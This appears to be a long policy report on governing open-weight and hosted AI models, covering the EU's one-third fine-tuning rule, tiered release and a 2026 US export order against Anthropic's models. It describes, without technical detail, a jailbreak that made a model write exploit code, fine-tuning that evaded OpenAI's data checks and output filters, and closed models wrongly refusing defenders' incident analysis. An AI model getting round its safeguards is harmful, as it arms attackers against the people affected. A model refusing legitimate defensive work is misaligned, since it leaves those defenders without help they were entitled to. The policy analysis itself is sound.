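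The best example in support of the letter's side came that same month, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, leading closed models refused to help because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack. The staff instead used open-weight models on their own machines. A company in that position needs help immediately and may not want to send its logs to an outside provider.

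This is good evidence that defenders should have some capable model that no provider can withhold. It is weaker evidence that they need the weights of the most capable models, since the open-weight models that Hugging Face used were presumably somewhat behind the best closed models. Providers could also give security teams managed access in advance.

The blogger Zvi had criticised a similar argument a few weeks earlier in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He wrote that it is already bad for attackers and defenders to have the same model, although it would be worse if the attackers had the better one. Publishing weights gives both sides the model on the same day. If a developer gives it to defenders first and publishes later, the defenders have time to repair their systems.

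However, software has survived attackers and defenders having access to the same tools before. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were rough. Teenagers brought down major websites when internet worms were new, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

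Defence is probably harder in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to be trialled, manufactured and distributed. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. Giving every vaccine laboratory the same model would not shorten most of that defensive work.

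Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also has slow physical work to do, which governments can obstruct by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports them in the case of novices using models from mid-2025. But they address how likely an attack is to succeed, while Amodei is mostly concerned with how bad a successful one would be, so both can be right. The letter's argument from cybersecurity therefore does little to justify publishing a model that could materially help with a pandemic virus.

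### Concentration, dependence and displacement

The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In June, for example, a federal order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models, and customers who depended on them lost access. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it.

Open weights spread control over models more than control over training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Users of open-weight models depend on a few developers to keep publishing, and Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest flagship model shows that a developer can stop. Users keep the models they already have but may have to wait for someone else to publish a better one.

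This dependence is greatest in poorer countries. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count that found only 39 countries had public cloud regions and only 30 of those had the specialised processors AI needs. A country without such hardware can't train a large model, but it can download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language and institutions. Buying access from a foreign provider has become much cheaper, but it still means sending data abroad and accepting the provider's terms.

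A restriction on all open weights would therefore do a lot of harm. One that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would do much less harm, because a country with only ordinary servers can't run the largest models. The letter itself recommends using small, specialised models for everyday work and keeping the most powerful ones for the problems that need them. The narrower restriction would remain less harmful only while small models are still fairly weak in dangerous subjects, which may not be for long.

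Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards less visible suppliers. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show people evading rules, but not that more people end up with a model that can help make a weapon. It is also hard to infer much about terrorists from office workers' use of prohibited tools.

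A more serious problem is that if the United States stopped its own companies from publishing strong models, users could switch to Chinese ones, about which American officials know less. Many have already switched without any such rule. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A restriction by one country would increase this switching and, like a national export licence, would leave comparable foreign models available.

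Gomes would prefer to allow wide publication and build checks into the chips that run the models. Such chips could record or limit what people do with a model, but he acknowledges that a small group using older chips would escape these checks for years.

### What the United States has decided

In 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now but monitor their risks. The Trump administration has been more openly supportive of open weights. It followed an executive order of 2 June 2026 with a voluntary framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Citing three unnamed people, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would not apply to open-weight models.

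That was still the position in late November, when a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. People familiar with the matter said President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned that month, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models.

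The exemption makes some sense while open-weight models trail closed ones, since the government has limited staff for testing. But the exemption depends on how a developer releases a model rather than on what the model can do, so an open-weight model that caught up would still be exempt. That seems backwards, because testing is most useful before an irreversible decision such as publishing weights, and a voluntary test would not have stopped any developer from publishing.

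American officials have put more pressure on Chinese models, though by late November they had not restricted them. The Treasury and the White House's science office have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Two Republican committee chairs in the House want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models and to give American developers of open-weight models more computing power. These proposals address dependence on China and would do almost nothing about a terrorist with a downloaded model, as Amodei said of the ban.

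Congress may take a different view in 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act. The changes reported so far concern safety incidents, state laws and AI systems that help build their successors, not the publication of weights.

### Denying access or preparing for it

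If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, making society harder to harm may be better. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected damage from a given capability at a given level of spread. The paper proposes adaptation as a complement to controls on which models developers build and how those models spread.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, gives adaptation a larger role. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and improving safeguards. She thinks this proposal confuses training the best model of the day with reaching a fixed level of capability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies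 that do it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, falls quickly.

She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

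Toner therefore recommends using what she calls the adaptation buffer:

adaptation buffer = date when a capability becomes widely available − date when people can clearly foresee it

Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by delaying the spread. She supports limited measures to delay it, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. During the buffer, governments would screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She presents these ideas as a sketch because she is not a biosecurity specialist.

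The buffer may be short. Toner judged that it had already begun for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research tool was "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. OpenAI launched that tool in February 2025 on a version of o3, and by January 2026 an open-weight model had overtaken o3 on Epoch AI's general index. By that crude measure, the buffer lasted about eleven months. That is very little time to build vaccine factories, though the figure for virology could be quite different.

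Toner accepts that adaptation might fail if AI advances very fast or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and has much less confidence in adaptation as a response to AI systems that escape human control.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about what denial would do to government. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before any demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think enforcing nonproliferation would require control over open weights and even over access to hosted models, and that the demands of enforcement would grow with each generation of models. They also think it would be brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat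 it and leave society unprepared. They accept some delay, writing that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders more time if done well.

Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is different because new abilities emerge that even its developers did not expect. Such surprises weaken any plan that relies on foreseeing a threat, including Toner's. They are less of a problem for general defences such as DNA screening or better ventilation, which work whichever model an attacker used. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also needs many agencies and companies to cooperate for years, and that the American government is bad at this.

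They also argue that nonproliferation delays the spread of dangerous models by only a few months, so preparing is more urgent. But such a short delay is also a problem for resilience. If a dangerous model will be public within months and the necessary defences take years, neither approach will protect anyone in the meantime. Restricting the model for nine months could be very useful if laboratories were about to install a new screening system, but would mostly postpone the problem if nobody was preparing.

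### Releasing models in tiers

Governments and developers can choose something between publishing a model and keeping it closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment and on evidence that it is safe. It points out that among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for open weights would treat very different models alike. At present, a company can freely publish a model that another company would have judged too dangerous.

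A developer might start by offering the model only through its own servers, then let approved customers fine-tune it there, then give copies to vetted laboratories, and finally publish the weights. It would move to the next stage only after tests showed that the risk was acceptable. Giving copies to laboratories is the most fragile stage, as the LLaMA leak suggests.

The tiers could also apply to versions of a model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training a model with removable modules, as in the experiment by Roland and colleagues. If this worked at full scale, a developer could publish the general model and keep the virology module for vetted scientists.

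Tiered release would put the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues would release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, and they warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. The letter's signatories instead want protections to follow demonstrated harms. Their rule is better for most software, because mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. It is a poor rule for a model that might help start a pandemic, because waiting for demonstrated harm would mean waiting for the pandemic. The sensible compromise seems to be to require evidence only for models above a certain level of capability. Amodei's exemption for weaker models has the same effect.

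### Whether a licence would be constitutional

An American law that required permission to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, the law might be a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, in part because they let an official suppress speech without first proving in court that it would do harm.

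The closest precedent is encryption, which the United States classified as a munition in the early 1990s when it was strong. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share the source code for an encryption algorithm called Snuffle or his academic paper about it. A federal district court held that the code and the paper were both speech. An appeals panel also ruled against the restrictions in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The rehearing never finished because the government had loosened the rules, so the case never produced a final appellate verdict, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026).

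Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. A programmer can read source code and learn the author's method from it, but nobody learns much by reading eight billion numbers, though researchers can study them with special tools. SAN reports that courts have treated code as speech only in narrow circumstances, when its expressive value outweighs its function. Weights seem more functional than expressive, so they may not meet that standard.

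Legal scholars disagree about how the First Amendment applies to laws restricting AI models. One article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", so laws that restrict them should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's answers are not well understood as communication from one person to another, but accepts that some laws on weights or answers could be unconstitutional.

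Preventing a biological attack would surely count as a compelling interest, so under strict scrutiny the dispute would probably be about whether the law was narrow enough. A licence required only for models that had done well on tests of dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend than one required for every model above a compute threshold, which would cover many harmless models. Research papers have much stronger protection than weights because they are plainly speech, so the government would probably struggle to stop a developer from explaining how to train a model, even if it could stop the developer from publishing one.

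In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out a model for such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time. To maintain a refusal, the censor has to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and the court has to rule promptly. For weights, the agency would also need to publish its standards so that developers know which test results would lead to a refusal.

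These protections could improve safety as well as free speech. Another article in Lawfare warns that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer, since approval may depend on a company's relations with the government. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, similarly objects to the June order because the government had not told the public what the specific threat was or what legal authority it had.

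But a short deadline would leave little time for thorough testing. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, not including the analysis. An agency that had to decide within a month would have to rely on automated tests or get the model from its developer well before the planned release.

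## When fine-tuning makes a new model: the EU's one-third rule

A law that requires a licence or a safety test for each new model must say when changing an existing model counts as making a new one. If every change counts, a hospital that adapts a published model to its own records has the same duties as the company that trained it, but if none do, someone can publish a far more dangerous version without having to test it or tell anyone. The European Union's AI Act left this open, and in July 2025 the European Commission proposed an answer based on computation.

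### Two classes of model

The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data takes roughly 10²³ FLOP, and training Qwen3-8B took about 17 times that. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

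The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission includes CBRN incidents among the risks these providers must address. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

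### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether

computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original training

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. If the original developer changes its own model after pretraining begins, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the final text states this limit explicitly.

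The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a larger model. On the usual estimate, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × N × new tokens) ÷ (6 × N × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

Ordinary training therefore exceeds the threshold if the modifier uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold would be 12 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently exceed it and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

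For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fine-tune of 10²² FLOP equals 0.02% of the original computation and would have to be nearly 1,700 times larger to cross the threshold. One example in the guidelines uses a processor with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At $2 an hour per processor, the fine-tune would cost about $11,000, and reaching the threshold would cost about $19 million.

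If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold.

| Original model | Original computation (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows this figure | Line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| A model with systemic risk | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

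The fallback is 17 times stricter for Qwen3-8B and 5 times stricter for the larger model. If a developer keeps its training computation secret, its customers can therefore face duties they would otherwise avoid.

The rule seems not to have changed in 2026. In May, the Commission's web page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the end of July, still gives 10²³ as the current criterion, although it dates the guidelines to 2026.

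### Small changes that matter

The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change a model significantly, but much smaller modifications can do so too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of ways to improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These were gains on particular benchmarks in 2023. Developers now build many of the same techniques into their models, so outsiders may have less to gain from them.

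Removing safeguards takes even less compute, and it can happen by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training.

The rule matters more for law-abiding modifiers, because a terrorist who retrained a model would not submit documents to the EU whatever the threshold. METR imagined one such modifier, a biology start-up that publishes its retrained model. If the start-up spends $1 million retraining the model in the example, it stays far below the threshold and apparently has no duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

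The European Commission could argue otherwise, because its general principle mentions systemic risk and the one-third threshold is only indicative. However, its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. A start-up that used less and read the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it did not have to do anything. Neither the principle nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

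Modifiers who exceed the one-third threshold need to document only their own changes and the data they added, provided the original model had no systemic risk. If it did, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the modifier takes on the full safety duties.

### What the original developer still owes

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life, including after release. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also infers that the original provider remains responsible for a modification below the threshold, even if someone else made it.

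Orrick adds an exception for a modified model that someone puts on the market under their own name or trademark. Many people who publish a fine-tuned model give it a new name. If the exception covered all of them, it would create many new providers, but the Commission says it wants very few.

Unless their model has systemic risk, developers of open-weight models don't have to write the technical documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Publishing a model where Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the EU market, wherever the developer is. The largest Chinese training runs, which ChinaTalk put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, are above the systemic-risk threshold, so the developers of any open-weight models they produced should have the full duties.

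Those duties are hard to carry out after publication. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but the order would affect only the official download. An open-weight developer therefore has to carry out most of these duties before release, by testing what others could turn the model into.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may not cover gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI tested this way. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed the guidelines assume. This leaves out some computation that the guidelines would count, such as generating private training data, but the total would have to nearly triple for the presumption to apply.

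Providers that follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, should update their documentation when a model changes. Under its safety chapter, they should also have safeguards that can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. No one has a reliable way to make published weights tamper-resistant, so open-weight developers can only partly meet this standard.

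The Code also covers monitoring after release. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade article, reports on a July 2026 meeting between the companies that signed the Code and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office said analysis of how people use a model can inform the risk assessment. A company that hosts its model has the logs to do this, while an open-weight developer would have to rely on other methods, such as testing the most popular modified versions on sites like Hugging Face. The AI Office also said providers may rely on the Code's marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, so an argument like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss should be harder to use in Europe.

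On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission has not named the recipients.

### How California and New York count

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company adds 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model in California. In Europe, the company would not become a provider, because it added only about a tenth of the original computation.

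If the original model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, even brief fine-tuning leaves the total above that threshold. Read literally, SB 53 might then treat whoever fine-tuned it as the developer of a frontier model. The legislators probably didn't intend this, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also requires a frontier developer to publish a report before it deploys a substantially modified version of its own model.

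The EU also counts the computation behind any weights that a model incorporates toward its total, but this and the one-third rule together seem to leave a gap. If someone adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the modifier is not a provider, and the original developer's model remains below the threshold. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

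Distillation is harder to fit into either method because the student model contains none of the teacher's weights. The EU guidelines exclude the computation used to train the teacher but include the computation used to generate private training data, even for answers the developer then discards. A company that distils a hosted model usually doesn't know how large that model is, so it can only guess how much computation was used to generate the data.

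Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law and may have removed this clause. The clause addressed proliferation better than the EU's method does, because a distilled model can gain abilities with far less computation than the original needed. But it would also have covered a distilled model that was good only at programming, and a regulator would have had to prove where the training data came from.

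### Testing what the modified model can do

A law could instead make someone a provider when their modification gives a model a dangerous capability, however little computation it took. The Commission can already designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for the protein model ESM3, which was trained with about a tenth of the threshold amount of computation. But ESM3 would first have to qualify as general-purpose, which is doubtful because it mainly designs proteins and the test is built around language, images and video.

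A capability test would also be easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU's rules nor the 2023 US executive order included an independent way to verify the computation a developer reports. An inspector who has the weights can run tests on them, but cannot tell from them how long the training run was.

The main objection is the number of models. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Few of the people who made them could properly test a model's knowledge of virology. The Commission chose computation as its measure partly because it is fairly easy to estimate. A regulator could limit required tests to cases where someone modifies an already capable model with data on a sensitive subject, but it would then have to define that subject, which raises the same difficulties as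 filtering.

Another option is to classify changes by kind. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would count system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial changes, and heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial ones. This would catch some dangerous changes that take little compute. However, "minor" is as hard to define as "significant", and much reinforcement learning only makes a model more polite.

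EU law already uses a test that does not depend on the amount of computation for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts as substantial only if the original provider did not plan for it in its first assessment. Applying this test to general-purpose models would reward developers who described their plans very broadly.

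### Duties on fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without receiving the weights. The guidelines say that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made such a modification. If the developer made it, the result is still the developer's model, and the developer's safety duties cover it. That seems right, because the developer can inspect the fine-tuning data, test the result and refuse to run it.

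A fine-tuning service should test the finished model as well as inspect the training data. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions, and evaded both the checks on the training data and the filters on requests and answers. Testing the model need not take much computing. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a full audit of fine-tuning methods like those it studied took minutes to hours, which made access a bigger obstacle than computation. A test for CBRN-relevant capabilities would need more expertise, but the service already has access.

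Strict duties could lead services to refuse legitimate work in biology, and some customers, such as hospitals, will not want anyone to inspect their data. The duties would also push some users towards open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune on rented processors. A law could extend the duties to companies that rent out processors, but those companies often can't see what a customer is training, and a small fine-tune looks much like any other job.

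### Making the modifier liable

Legislators could let modifiers work without permission but make them pay if their version causes harm. Williams and colleagues discuss clarifying how tort law, which lets people sue for damage, applies to modifiers. Relying on liability avoids testing thousands of harmless models and gives a reputable company a reason to check its own work.

Liability is weak against the harms that matter most in this report. No start-up could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and someone who publishes a modified model anonymously may never appear in court. Victims would also have to show that the modification contributed to the harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm, which they suggest may be partly because this link is hard to prove. Requiring insurance would help cover compensation, but only for modifiers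 whom the authorities can find.

Williams and colleagues expect rules for the original developers to be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. For hosted models, the original developer can take most of the necessary precautions. For open-weight models, it can act only before publication, so the law would also need to place some duty on people who publish modified versions in sensitive fields, and that duty would have to apply at much less than a third of the original computation.

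## Controlling the use of a hosted model: the US order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A developer that hosts its model keeps every copy, so it can still decide who uses the model after release. A government can also intervene after release, because it has only one company to instruct. The United States did so in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either model.

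### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, as do the later 5.1 versions. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort, as recounted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*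 (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any company incorporated outside the US. The requirement therefore applied to foreign users both inside and outside the country, including some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

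### What Anthropic disputed

Lutnick did not say what the danger was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. It argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once, although Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

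Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If these results are right, the order kept little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. The same trick might have got more out of Fable on a harder target. Amazon's finding is also somewhat more serious than Anthropic's first statement suggested, because that statement did not mention the exploit code.

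The government's case is harder to assess because officials published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre, as the body that does such evaluations. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said no such review was required. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

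A bypass of Fable's safeguards also does not explain why the order included Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and a short list of users. Worry about foreign access to Mythos might explain it, but Lutnick did not give that reason.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for, by Quartz's (2026) estimate, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The waiver also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, is reasonable if the main worry is unknown users, since the government had a list of everyone who would get it. The waiver also changed the basis for access from citizenship to employer, which Anthropic could check.

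Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

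Anthropic also announced that it will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and it promised staff and computing power for government testing. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would cover how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily someone could learn the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. An agreed scale would have given both sides a more definite basis for their arguments in June.

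The order affected other companies too. Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, but said it did not want this to become the long-term practice. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The system is voluntary mostly in name, since companies now know, as Kessler told the House committee, that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

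### Whether using a model is an export

In his letter, Lutnick assumed that someone who sends Claude a question and reads the answer has received an export, even though the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. An ordinary export moves an item to another country, but American law also recognises a "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under this rule, an engineer who shows a foreign colleague a controlled design has exported it to the colleague's country.

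The difficulty is whether access to a hosted model counts as a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. Claude's users see neither its weights nor its source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control it.

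The government has some arguments too. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the cautious choice when a jailbreak might give foreigners cyber weapons. Officials could also argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from object code, the version a computer runs. A skilled person can partly do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

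The government's best argument is probably that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon. The user clearly receives such an answer, so there is no question about whether it was released. But this argument would justify requiring a licence only for certain answers. To justify banning every foreigner from using the model for any purpose, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the factual point in dispute.

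Lutnick's two legal grounds also fit the order poorly. One provision permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will support military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern, but found no precedent for using the provision to require licences for every foreign person regardless of country.

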